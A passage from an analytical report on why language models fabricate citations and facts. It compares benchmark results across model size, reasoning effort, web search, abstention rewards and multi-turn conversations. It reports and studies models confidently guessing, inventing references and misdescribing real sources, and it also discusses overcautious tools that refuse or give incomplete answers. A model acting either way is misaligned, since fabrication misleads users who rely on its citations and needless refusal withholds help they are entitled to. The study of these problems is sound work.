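The formula contains no term for the number of parameters. A larger model can memorize more of what it reads, but it can't learn a birthday that appears in none of its training documents. Reasoning doesn't help with such facts either, but it does help when a model can work out the answer. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

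The bound fits citations less well than birthdays because it assumes that every possible answer is equally likely, and a paper's topic gives some clue to its year and journal. Another limitation is that the underlying framework, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, defines a fact as any statement in the collection from which the training documents come, whether or not it is true (*Innovation*, 2026). A model that repeats a common misquotation is not hallucinating by that definition, although a reader who checked the source would disagree.

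More importantly for this view, the bound applies only to a model that has just finished pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Later training can move a language model partway toward this behavior, and how far depends on what that training rewards.

### Reasoning training and refusal

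Training that rewards reasoning often makes models less willing to refuse questions that have no answer. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied this effect using synthetic unanswerable math problems. Such a problem might ask how long a train journey takes but leave out the train's speed. They found that reinforcement learning reduced refusals, and they call this the "hallucination tax" on the gain in reasoning. They blame rewards that don't discourage confident answers to ambiguous questions, and suggest that the training data may contain too few refusals or give them no credit.

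*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in a broader test of 20 leading models on 20 datasets of questions that call for abstention. Some of the questions have no known answer or omit a necessary detail, and others rest on a false premise or outdated information. Training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, and did so even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers explicitly train reasoning models. Making models larger helped little, which agrees with the HALoGEN result that larger models were not necessarily better at tasks they should refuse.

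These findings support the incentive view, since neither larger size nor longer reasoning led models to decline. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but don't express it by abstaining. If so, they already have the information they need to decline, which suggests that they fail to do so out of habit rather than for lack of knowledge or thinking time.

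However, unanswerable questions differ from most citation requests, which have an answer that the model hasn't learned. The false-premise questions are closest to citation work because they resemble a request for the holding of a case that no court decided.

### Measuring guesses and knowledge separately

AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, covers the more ordinary situation. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites Kalai and colleagues' argument as a reason for penalizing wrong guesses more than abstentions. An automated agent writes the questions from reliable documents, and people review them. The six subject areas are business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

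The current version, v1.1, dates from October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it has 3,000 questions that require a written answer. The firm asks each model every question once, without search or other tools, and keeps the test set private. For the update, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and rewrote flawed ones. Models score about 2 points lower on average than on the original version, so comparisons between versions are approximate.

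Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The guess rate treats partial answers and refusals as questions the model did not get right. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Each error loses one point, so guessing raises the expected score when a model is more than 50% confident.

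None of these is the share of questions that end in a false answer, but a short formula gives it:

wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × guess rate

At high effort, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had an accuracy of 58% and a guess rate of 11%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), so it answered about 42% × 11% = 4.6% of the questions wrongly. Where the firm's text omits the accuracy or the guess rate, the missing figure can be calculated from the net score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a guess rate of 50% and a net score of 48, which imply an accuracy of about 65%. Claude Fable 5.2 had an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and had a guess rate of about 57%.

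| Model and effort | Correct | Guess rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 57% | 12% | 13% |

The last column, the closest of the four to a hallucination rate for cited text, ignores partial answers.

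Fable 5.2 had a higher guess rate than Opus 5.5 but gave fewer wrong answers, because it knew more and so had fewer questions to guess at. The guess rate alone doesn't show this benefit of what is probably a larger model. The gap between companies is wider. Carbon answered fewer questions correctly than either Claude model, yet it gave less than half as many wrong answers as Fable 5.2 and about a quarter as many as Opus 5.5. Knowledge can't explain that difference, so it must come mostly from how each company trained its model to behave when unsure.

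On the original version, the ranking of model tiers can depend on the measure used. In March 2026, figures on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page implied that Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning gave wrong answers to 22% of all questions (25% of the 86% it did not answer correctly), against about 32% for Claude Opus 4.6 at max effort. Haiku made fewer errors per question because it left most of the questions unanswered. It answered only 14% of them correctly, against 46% for Opus, and about 61% of the answers it gave were wrong, against 41% for Opus.

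### How much an error costs

In the net score, one false answer cancels one true one. That may suit a quiz, but a lawyer would not accept an invented precedent to get one more real one. Applying Kalai and colleagues' penalties to the same results changes the models' ranking.

| Model and effort | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 46 | 42 | 29 |
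| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 67 | 43 | −29 |

The published figures are rounded, which could shift the last column by up to about ten points. Fable 5.2 leads clearly with a penalty of 1 and is level with the two Gemini models with a penalty of 3. With a penalty of 9, the most cautious model scores highest even though it answered the fewest questions correctly. Some models might have declined more often if the instructions had stated the larger penalties. This is why Kalai and colleagues want an explicit threshold. Without one, scores partly depend on how much caution the test's designer preferred.

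### What a new version can change

If guessing is a trained habit, developers should be able to reduce it without adding knowledge. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 55.9% of the original questions correctly and had a net score of 16, so it answered about 40% incorrectly. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had nearly the same accuracy, 55.3%, but a net score of 33, so it answered only about 22% incorrectly. The implied guess rate fell from about 90% to 50%. Because the new model recalled no more facts, its higher net score came from guessing less.

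OpenAI made a similar change. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the guess rate at max effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Astra launched at two and a half times Sol's price, so it may also be a larger model, but greater knowledge could explain only a small part of the drop in errors. If accuracy rose from 55% to 59%, for example, the share of questions answered wrongly would fall from 41% to 38% at the old guess rate, and to 21% at the new one.

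A smaller change came a few weeks later, when GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days. The basic price stayed the same, so price was not a factor. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the guess rate fell from 60% to 54% and accuracy rose 8 points, so both caution and knowledge improved.

Newer versions don't always guess less. In tests of two Anthropic models on the original questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guess rate rose from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1, and accuracy from 65.4% to 67.2%. Wrong answers increased from 22.0% to 23.8%, about as much as right ones. The net score therefore didn't change under a rule that deducts one point per error, which gives a developer no reason to prefer either model. If the rule deducted three points per error, Fable 5 would have scored higher.

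OpenAI's latest models, released in November 2026, also guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives guess rates at max effort of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the test. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was second only to Fable 5.2's, so it was between Opus 5.5's 65% and Fable 5.2's 79%. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore gave wrong answers to between about 12% and 21% of all questions. GPT-6 Astra gave wrong answers to at least 17%, because its net score was no higher than Opus 5.5's. GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore have given fewer wrong answers than GPT-6 Astra despite guessing more readily.

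### Effort settings

The same calculation helps explain why more reasoning affects models so differently. Accuracy generally rises with reasoning effort. On the original questions, GPT-5 answered 28.1% correctly at minimal effort, 37.4% at low, 38.9% at medium and 40.7% at high. Most of the gain came from the first step, as it did for GPT-5.2 on HalluHard's legal questions. The effect on wrong answers depends on whether the model also becomes more willing to guess.

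Fable 5.2 hardly changed between high and max effort. Its accuracy rose from 77% to 79% and its net score from 64 to 67, so it still answered about 12% to 13% of all questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon did become less cautious with more effort, as its guess rate rose from 4% at medium to 11% at high. At medium, it must have answered fewer than 4% of the questions wrongly whatever its accuracy, and about 2% if its accuracy was near the 58% it reached at high. At high effort it answered 4.6% wrongly, which is roughly twice that 2% but still low.

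In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, longer reasoning mostly changed how often a model answered. These results fit that pattern and suggest that the effect of reasoning effort depends partly on earlier training. A model that has learned to answer only when its confidence is high will not guess unless reasoning raises its confidence considerably, while one that has learned to guess will do so at any effort setting.

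### OpenAI's own figures for Astra

Companies also publish hallucination rates from internal tests, and these can look far better. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, written for Fortune magazine, Forlini (2026) used archived copies of OpenAI's announcement to track changes in these rates. The first version, on September 3, listed rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By that evening, the rates were 2% and 9.4%. A day later, they were back to the original figures.

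OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model and the setup, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate. That explanation is reasonable for a test with a typical score of 60%, but a 2.2-point drop halves a rate of 4.2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside the company can work out a margin of error. For a rate of 4.2%, the margin would be about 1.8 points either way with 500 independent items and about 0.6 with 5,000.

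In every version, Astra's rate was less than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Artificial Analysis also found an improvement. The rates themselves can't be compared, because Artificial Analysis chooses hard questions and divides errors by the number of questions a model doesn't answer correctly, while OpenAI's report doesn't describe its test well enough to show what 4.2% is a percentage of.

### Rewarding abstention

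Test designers have begun to act on the incentive argument. In the October 2026 version of its Intelligence Index, which ranks models across nine tests, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the avoidance of guesses (100% minus the guess rate) a weight of 5%. A model that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong and declines 200 would receive 6 points for accuracy and 2.5 for avoiding guesses. If it then answered 100 of the questions it had declined and got half of them right, its accuracy would rise to 65%, but its guess rate would rise from 50% to 71% and its total would fall from 8.5 points to 7.9. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam with a weight of 10%, guessing can still raise a score because only right answers count.

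Developers can also change the problems they train models on. Song, Shi and Zhao added their unanswerable problems to reinforcement learning and found this a simple and effective way to limit the drop in refusals. This result supports their diagnosis, because they changed only the mix of problems and kept the same training method.

A simple calculation suggests that rewarding a model for declining unsolvable problems can still teach it to answer when it will probably be wrong. Suppose the model earns one point for solving a solvable problem or declining an unsolvable one, and nothing otherwise. If u is the chance that the problem is unsolvable and p is the chance of solving it if it is solvable, answering earns (1 − u)p on average and declining earns u. With p at 30% and u at 50%, answering earns 0.15 and declining earns 0.5, so the model learns to decline. If u is only 10%, answering earns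 0.27 and declining earns 0.1, so the model learns to answer even though it will be wrong about three times in four.

Training of this kind should therefore help a model detect that a case or paper doesn't exist. It doesn't reward declining when the paper exists but the model has retained little about it, and Fan and colleagues found that models were already more likely to give false answers about obscure real items than about fictitious ones. Teaching a model to decline in such cases requires a penalty for wrong answers, such as the 3 points that correspond to 75% confidence. With this penalty, however, declining everything scores better than trying early in training, when a model gets most hard questions wrong, so the model could learn to refuse questions it might have learned to answer.

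### Refusing more is not knowing more

Critics of the incentive view can reply that a low guess rate is easy to achieve. The three lowest on the current AA-Omniscience list belong to Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, Gemini 4 Argon and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model with a guess rate of 8%. A model that small can't store many facts, and its predecessors in the 1-billion-parameter range answered only about 6% of the original questions correctly. It gives few false answers because it declines nearly every question, but a student who needs sources would get almost nothing from it.

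Among open-weight models, Artificial Analysis (2026) generally finds a strong relationship between size and accuracy. Llama 3.1, for example, scored 8.1% on the original questions with 8 billion parameters and 19.4% with 70 billion. Changing the training incentives could not make the smaller model recall facts it never stored. But the Gemini and GPT-6 results show that developers can cut wrong answers by about half between versions while accuracy stays level or rises.

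Caution seems to reduce the number of correct answers. Out of every 100 questions, Carbon answered 10 more correctly than Argon and only 2 or 3 more incorrectly. If the two models had about the same knowledge, Argon declined questions that it would have answered correctly about four times in five. But Carbon may have more knowledge, and the two figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

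A more serious problem for citation work is that a model can easily decline a short question. "I don't know" is a complete answer to one question about a court case, but a user who asks for a literature review with a source for every sentence has in effect asked the model not to leave blanks. The model can still leave out a doubtful detail, write a shorter review or mark a sentence as unsupported. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong marking gives no credit for omitting dubious details or asking for clarification, so training aimed at tests marked this way does little to teach these habits.

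Rewarding a model for answering "I don't know" to a whole question may not teach it to leave unsupported claims out of a long answer. That would require training that scores each claim separately and penalizes a false citation more than a missing one. GPT-5.2 failed less often than GPT-5 on HalluHard without having better recall, which suggests that developers can make some progress on long answers by changing a model's behavior.

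## The view that access to sources matters more than size or reasoning

A model that can look up a paper doesn't need to have memorized it. On HalluHard, turning on web search lowered the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. Both drops were larger than any from moving up one model tier (at most 13.9 points, from Haiku to Sonnet) or turning on reasoning (at most 7.0 points, for GPT-5). Law was an exception for GPT-5.2, because going from no reasoning to low effort cut its hallucination rate there by 17.6 points, while search didn't cut it.

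| Model | Search | Average | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | off | 53.8 | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | on | 38.2 | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | off | 60.0 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | on | 30.2 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

Fan and colleagues ran only these two models with search because their judge couldn't open the links that Google's search service returned, and the open-weight models had no built-in search in the versions offered to developers. HalluHard therefore can't show whether a small model with search would do as well as a large one.

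Search helped most in research and medicine, where size and reasoning had helped least. Opus's rate fell by 54.4 points in research and 56.4 in medicine. With search, its rates in all four subjects ranged from 29.0% to 33.0%, so research papers were no longer harder for it than legal doctrines. One would expect this if most of its earlier errors came from facts too rare to memorize, since a search engine can often find a guideline that few other documents mention.

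GPT-5.2 fabricated less than Opus when answering from memory but more when using search. Using sources well therefore seems to be partly a separate skill from recalling facts or declining to guess.

### Law and code

With search, GPT-5.2's fabrication rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6% on legal tasks, and Opus's rose from 25.7% to 29.0% on coding tasks. Both increases are small enough to be chance, so they are better taken as no improvement than as evidence of harm. But search cut Opus's rate on legal tasks by 11.8 points and halved GPT-5.2's rate on coding tasks.

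GPT-5.2's results on legal questions fit poorly with the view that access to sources matters most. With search and medium effort, its fabrication rate was 35.6%. Without search, the rate was 28.8% at low effort and 25.7% at high effort. On these questions, a lawyer would have done better to raise the effort setting than to turn on search. Fan and colleagues did not test high effort with search, which might have done better still.

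HalluHard doesn't explain the result, but the form of legal citations may be part of the reason. The benchmark asks models for the exact page or paragraph of each authority, and the judge fails a citation if any such detail is wrong. Free web pages about a case often leave out the page numbers of the printed law reports, so a model that has read one may know the holding but still have to supply the page number from memory. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't separate reference failures from content failures in law.

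With search, GPT-5.2 improved in all four programming languages. Its Python rate fell from 30.0% to 11.3%, which more than made up for the slight worsening that reasoning had caused. Opus's rate stayed at 30.0% in R, rose by two or three points in Python and Scala, and rose from 23.3% to 32.0% in Elixir. Even the Elixir rise could be chance, since it rests on 150 answers per run. The documentation that helped GPT-5.2 was presumably also available to Opus. Opus may have searched less often when writing code, because search tools usually run only when the model calls them.

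Newer models also hallucinate often with search. On an updated set of HalluHard questions, the hallucination rate with search was reportedly 38.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 27.2% for GPT-6 Astra. These rates can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because the questions changed. But Fable 5 did much better than Opus 4.5 on Li's recall questions, so even better recall combined with web access did not bring its rate close to zero.

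### Real sources that don't support the claim

For research questions, Fan and colleagues published separate rates for reference failures and content failures. Because a claim can fail on both, subtracting reference failures from all failures gives the share of claims that cite a source correctly but misdescribe its contents.

| Model | Search | Reference failures | Content failures | All failed claims | Correct reference, unsupported content |
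|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | off | 28.1 | 73.8 | 75.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | on | 6.4 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | off | 38.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | on | 7.0 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.6 |

Search removed about four fifths of the wrong references for both models, but it reduced unsupported content much more for Opus than for GPT-5.2. Among claims with a correct reference, the share with unsupported content fell from about 74% to 24% for Opus and from about 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2. Because GPT-5.2 also had many more correct references with search, the share of all its claims that attached unsupported content to a correct reference fell only from 47.2% to 46.2%.

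Search affects how a reader should check the answers. When GPT-5.2 answers without search, a reader who confirms that each reference exists and has the right details, but doesn't read it, would catch 37% of the failed claims (28.1 of 75.3). With search, the same check would catch only 12% (6.4 of 52.6), although the answers contain fewer errors overall.

Fan and colleagues say content failures persist because many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links their searches returned. The models then have to fill in details such as the sample size from memory or by inference. The content failure in the SimpleQA example could have arisen this way, since a reader who sees only that SimpleQA tests factual knowledge might wrongly assume that it covers recent events.

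Their other reason is that the two models chose different sources. Claude cited far more encyclopedic pages, while GPT more often found research papers. An encyclopedia entry is usually an ordinary web page that a model can read in full, and it states its main points in general terms. Opus's lower rate may therefore come partly from choosing sources that are easier to read and describe. These sources may be good enough for a student who wants background on a method, but they often aren't for a literature review, where readers expect a citation to the paper that reported the finding.

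The scoring may exaggerate the difference somewhat. The judge is given only about 1,500 words of the most relevant text for each claim, so it's more likely to miss a supporting passage in a long paper than in a short web page. But it agreed with human annotators on 97.0% of reference decisions and 87.9% of content decisions, so its mistakes would have to be concentrated in GPT-5.2's results to explain a 22-point gap in content failures.

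A fair test of how accurately the two models report their sources would give both the same full-text papers. Until someone runs that test, HalluHard supports the narrower conclusion that search prevents most invented references, but whether the cited sources support the model's claims depends on which sources it can open and which it cites.

### Smaller models with search

If search supplies the facts a small model lacks, the gap between large and small models should shrink when search is on. OpenAI tested this with its GPT-5 models and two older reasoning models, using questions that call for long answers. One of the tests, FActScore, has models write biographies and checks each fact separately. The table compares error rates on that test with browsing off to the rates OpenAI published for browsing on.

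| Model | FActScore errors, browsing off | FActScore errors, browsing on |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |

Browsing cut every model's error rate by about three quarters or more. The smallest GPT-5 model, nano, made fewer errors with browsing than the largest made without it, which is the best evidence here that search can make up for size. Browsing also erased o3's 13.5-point lead over the smaller o4-mini. Within the GPT-5 family, it narrowed the gap between nano and the full model from 4.1 points to 1.1, but nano's error rate was still about twice as high.

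The same figures are strong evidence against treating search as the deciding factor. gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors without browsing (3.7%) than o3 did with it (5.7%), and the same was true on OpenAI's two other sets of long-answer questions. Both models reason, so the difference must come from size or the rest of their training. A developer can evidently gain as much by changing how a model behaves as by giving it a browser, at least for well-documented subjects like these.

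The gap between newer models narrows similarly on Google's FACTS leaderboard, which scores models separately on questions they must answer from memory and questions they can research with a search tool. Claude Haiku 5.5 reportedly scored 13.1% from memory and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.8%. With search, they scored 80.3% and 88.4%, so the gap fell from 45.7 points to 8.1.

The two parts use different questions, so the 67-point difference between Haiku's scores doesn't measure what search added. The scores also count correct answers, not fabrications, and Haiku may have declined many of the questions it couldn't answer from memory. With search, the smaller model still missed about 1.7 times as many questions as the larger one (19.7% against 11.6%). Someone who asks for many facts in one answer would notice that difference.

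Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google created the benchmark and that a Google model topped it. The article credits the company with several safeguards, including a private set of questions, outside data from Wikipedia and the search engine Brave, and detailed documentation. The conflict of interest matters little when comparing two Anthropic models. A more serious limitation for citation work is that the test conditions are synthetic, while journalists and researchers work with messier material and specialized subjects.

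### Keeping to a supplied text

Once a model has found a source, it still has to report it accurately. The software company Vectara tests this step alone by giving models an article to summarize, so they don't have to recall or find anything. The test shows whether size and reasoning help a model keep to what the article says.

Vectara replaced its original set of 1,000 articles after the best models' scores had become close. The newer set has more than 7,700 articles, up to 32,000 tokens long, on subjects including law, medicine, finance and sports. About half are simple, such as a news feature on panic attacks, and half are complex, such as a reference manual for an electronic chip. Vectara instructs the model to use only the passage, infer nothing and keep the summary within 20% of the original length.

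An automated scorer called HHEM then rates each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. It leaves out articles that a model declined to summarize, so Vectara also reports how often each model answered.

On this test, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models reportedly did best. GPT-5.4 nano had a rate of 3.1%, compared with 5.5% for mini and 7.0% for the full model. GPT-5.2 also did worse with more reasoning. Its rate was 8.4% at low effort and 10.8% at high effort. The test uses enough articles that gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

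Vectara's first results were similar. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate at 3.3%, while the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. Several other models known for their reasoning, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, were above 10%.

One likely reason is that a larger model has learned more facts that it could add. The panic attack article mentions the DSM-5, a manual for diagnosing mental disorders, and a model might add to its summary that the American Psychiatric Association publishes it. That is true, but if the passage doesn't mention it, the summary breaks the instructions. A small model may not have learned that fact. Reasoning gives a model more opportunity to connect the passage with other information it has learned, or to draw conclusions that the writer left open.

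An addition of this kind isn't a fabrication as researchers usually define it, because other evidence supports it, but it becomes a content failure when the model cites the article for it. That would matter to someone preparing a court filing, since an opponent will check whether the cited page contains the statement, while a reader who only wants to understand panic attacks might welcome the extra fact.

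Length may also explain part of the pattern, as it may for Python programs on HalluHard, because a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary count as a failure. If each sentence has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a four-sentence summary fails 3.9% of the time and an eight-sentence summary 7.7%. That difference is close to the gap between GPT-5.4 nano and the full model, yet it arises with identical reliability per sentence. Vectara publishes average summary lengths alongside the rates, and comparisons between models should consider both.

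The scorer's errors matter more when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a model adds something unsupported to 2% of its summaries, and the scorer catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of the sound ones. The published rate would be 6.5%, and about three quarters of the flagged summaries would be false alarms. If the scorer more often flags summaries that heavily rephrase the original, it could also rank a fluent large model below a small one that mostly copies. Using more articles reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct a bias like this.

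Vectara has a commercial interest in the results because it sells access to the scorer and a product that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement recommends both. Frequent failures by leading models make such products look more necessary. The company has no obvious reason to favor small models over large ones, so its interest casts more doubt on the overall level of the rates than on the ranking of the models. It also keeps the articles private, which stops developers from training on them but prevents others from checking the scores.

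Reasoning did help Sonnet 4.6 with the long computer records in HalluWorld. Those questions required inference from the records, while Vectara tells models not to infer anything. Reasoning probably helps when a citation task requires comparing parts of a document, and may hurt when the task only requires repeating its contents.

### Finding the right source

A model has to find a suitable source before it can report it accurately. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and Together AI gave six popular models web search and asked them questions about the news. According to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, the models had the most trouble finding relevant reports. A model can describe an article faithfully and still mislead the user if the article covers a different event or predates an important development.

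Search results can also contradict one another. Pham and colleagues (2025) built the *SealQA* test from factual questions for which web searches return conflicting, noisy or unhelpful pages. On its hardest set, o3 answered 17.1% of the questions correctly and o4-mini 6.3%, each at the reasoning effort setting where it scored best. These scores are low partly because Pham and colleagues chose questions that ordinary chat models almost always got wrong. The larger model did better, so size may still matter when sources disagree.

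As o3, o4-mini and o3-mini reasoned longer on SealQA, their accuracy often stopped rising early or fell. But more reasoning with a search tool clearly helped GPT-5 mini on the hard research questions that Zhao and colleagues used.

The difference may come from what the extra reasoning has to do. On a hard research question, a model can use it to plan another search, which may find the answer. When two pages give different dates for the same event, the model has to judge which page is more trustworthy, and reasoning longer about the same two pages adds no evidence. The model may even reason its way to the wrong date, much as gpt-oss-20b did with John Mylopoulos, except that it would have a real web page to cite.

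### Legal research tools and medical answers

Professional research tools search collections of reliable documents, which should avoid some of the problems of web search. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested such tools from the two largest legal publishers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its answers and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in 33%. GPT-4, answering the same questions without a legal database, hallucinated in 43%.

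Access to a legal database thus seems to have helped, though the tools and GPT-4 also differed in other ways. The benefit depended heavily on the product, since Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as Lexis+ AI. A third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate but gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. Like the very cautious models on AA-Omniscience, it traded usefulness for a low hallucination rate.

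These results are directly relevant to HalluHard, because Fan and colleagues took 200 of their 250 legal questions from this study. The rates aren't comparable, since Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers, while HalluHard counts individual claims and requires a citation for each. But models with access to sources failed often on both, and HalluHard tested models released well over a year later.

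*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) tested whether cited sources supported the statements attached to them, using 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

Those two figures suggest that the errors cluster. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, 51% of answers with two statements would contain at least one unsupported statement, as would 83% of answers with five. Since medical answers usually contain several statements, a rate of just under half means that some answers must have had many unsupported statements and others none. A patient who finds one bad citation in an answer therefore has reason to distrust the rest of it.

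### Whether results without search still matter

In July 2026, the researcher Florian Brand argued that the only HalluHard results that matter are those with search. Maksym Andriushchenko, one of the benchmark's creators, replied that searching for every statement costs too much.

Brand's position makes sense for the work that HalluHard imitates. A lawyer or doctor who needs sources has little reason to turn search off, and should not use Opus without it, given the model's 84% rate on research questions. Results without search can also lead to the wrong choice of model. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus without search, but Opus did better once both could search.

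HalluHard's judge, which searches the web for each claim it checks, gives a rough idea of the cost. The search queries for ten answers, containing about 120 claims in total, cost around 11 cents. That is about a cent per answer, excluding the cost of the model that plans the searches and reads the results. This would be negligible for a law firm, but a free chatbot that sent a billion answers a day would pay about $11 million a day, and its users would also have to wait longer. Checking by hand is far slower. Two annotators needed around ten hours to extract and check a similar number of claims.

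A company could reduce the cost by searching only when the model is unsure. Fan and colleagues make a similar recommendation, that models should be more aware of their own uncertainty and rely on web search for niche facts. But the model has to detect its uncertainty first, so it won't search if it is confidently wrong about which court decided a case.

Andriushchenko's side of the argument holds even where search is available, because a model with a search tool still writes many sentences from memory. These include background that seems too familiar to check and details missing from the pages it found. The model's hallucination rate without search is the better guide to how far a reader can trust those sentences.

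## Whether errors carry from turn to turn

In the SimpleQA example, the model made its mistake in the second turn and repeated it in the third. If models often build on their own mistakes like this, an improvement measured on first answers may shrink as the conversation goes on. Larger models and longer reasoning may also differ in whether they prevent errors from carrying over.

Errors carry over from turn to turn only if a mistake in one answer makes mistakes in later answers more likely. Errors can accumulate over a conversation without this happening. If every answer has a 20% chance of containing a serious false claim, regardless of the earlier answers, 49% of three-turn conversations will contain at least one.

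### Results by turn on HalluHard

Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine, but fell in coding. They attribute the rise to self-conditioning, because the same wrong citations often appeared in several turns. To support this, they counted how many incorrect references in first answers to research questions reappeared in later ones.

| Model | Reasoning | Incorrect references in first answers | Repeated later | Share repeated |
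|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | off | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 | on | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | off | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | off | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | on | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | on | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |

With reasoning on, the share of wrong references that the models repeated rose for GPT-5 and fell for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek. None of the three differences is clearly larger than chance, even if every reference counts as independent. Across all three models, the share was 8.9% without reasoning and 6.9% with it, a difference too small to show that reasoning helps.

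Repeats this rare can't explain much of the rise. If each of GPT-5.2's 34 repeated references led to one checked claim in the second answer and one in the third, they would account for 68 of the roughly 1,000 claims checked in those turns, or 6.8%. But without the repeats, the model would presumably have cited something else, and about 79% of its research claims fail anyway. The repeats would raise the later hallucination rate by only about 1.4 percentage points. The same calculation for Opus 4.5 gives 0.3 points. These estimates would be higher if one false reference often supported several claims in the same answer.

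A repeated reference doesn't prove self-conditioning either. Yao and colleagues found that some models repeatedly give the same wrong answer when asked a question afresh. Such a model could invent the same reference in the third turn without having seen its first answer.

Counting references misses other ways for errors to carry over. In the SimpleQA example, the model gave the correct reference both times but repeated a false description of the paper. A false statement can also lead the model to make new ones consistent with it. The low counts therefore weaken the evidence for self-conditioning on HalluHard but don't rule it out.

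### Harder questions

The later questions may be harder. In law, the model playing the user is told to be specific and to focus on precedents, cases or principles. The model being tested can answer the opening question about a witness's testimony from well-known doctrine, but a natural follow-up would ask for a case in which a court admitted a similar statement, which takes much more obscure knowledge. The hallucination rate could then rise even if the first answer had been perfect. The follow-up can also carry an error forward, because a simulated user who reads about an invented case may ask what the court held in it.

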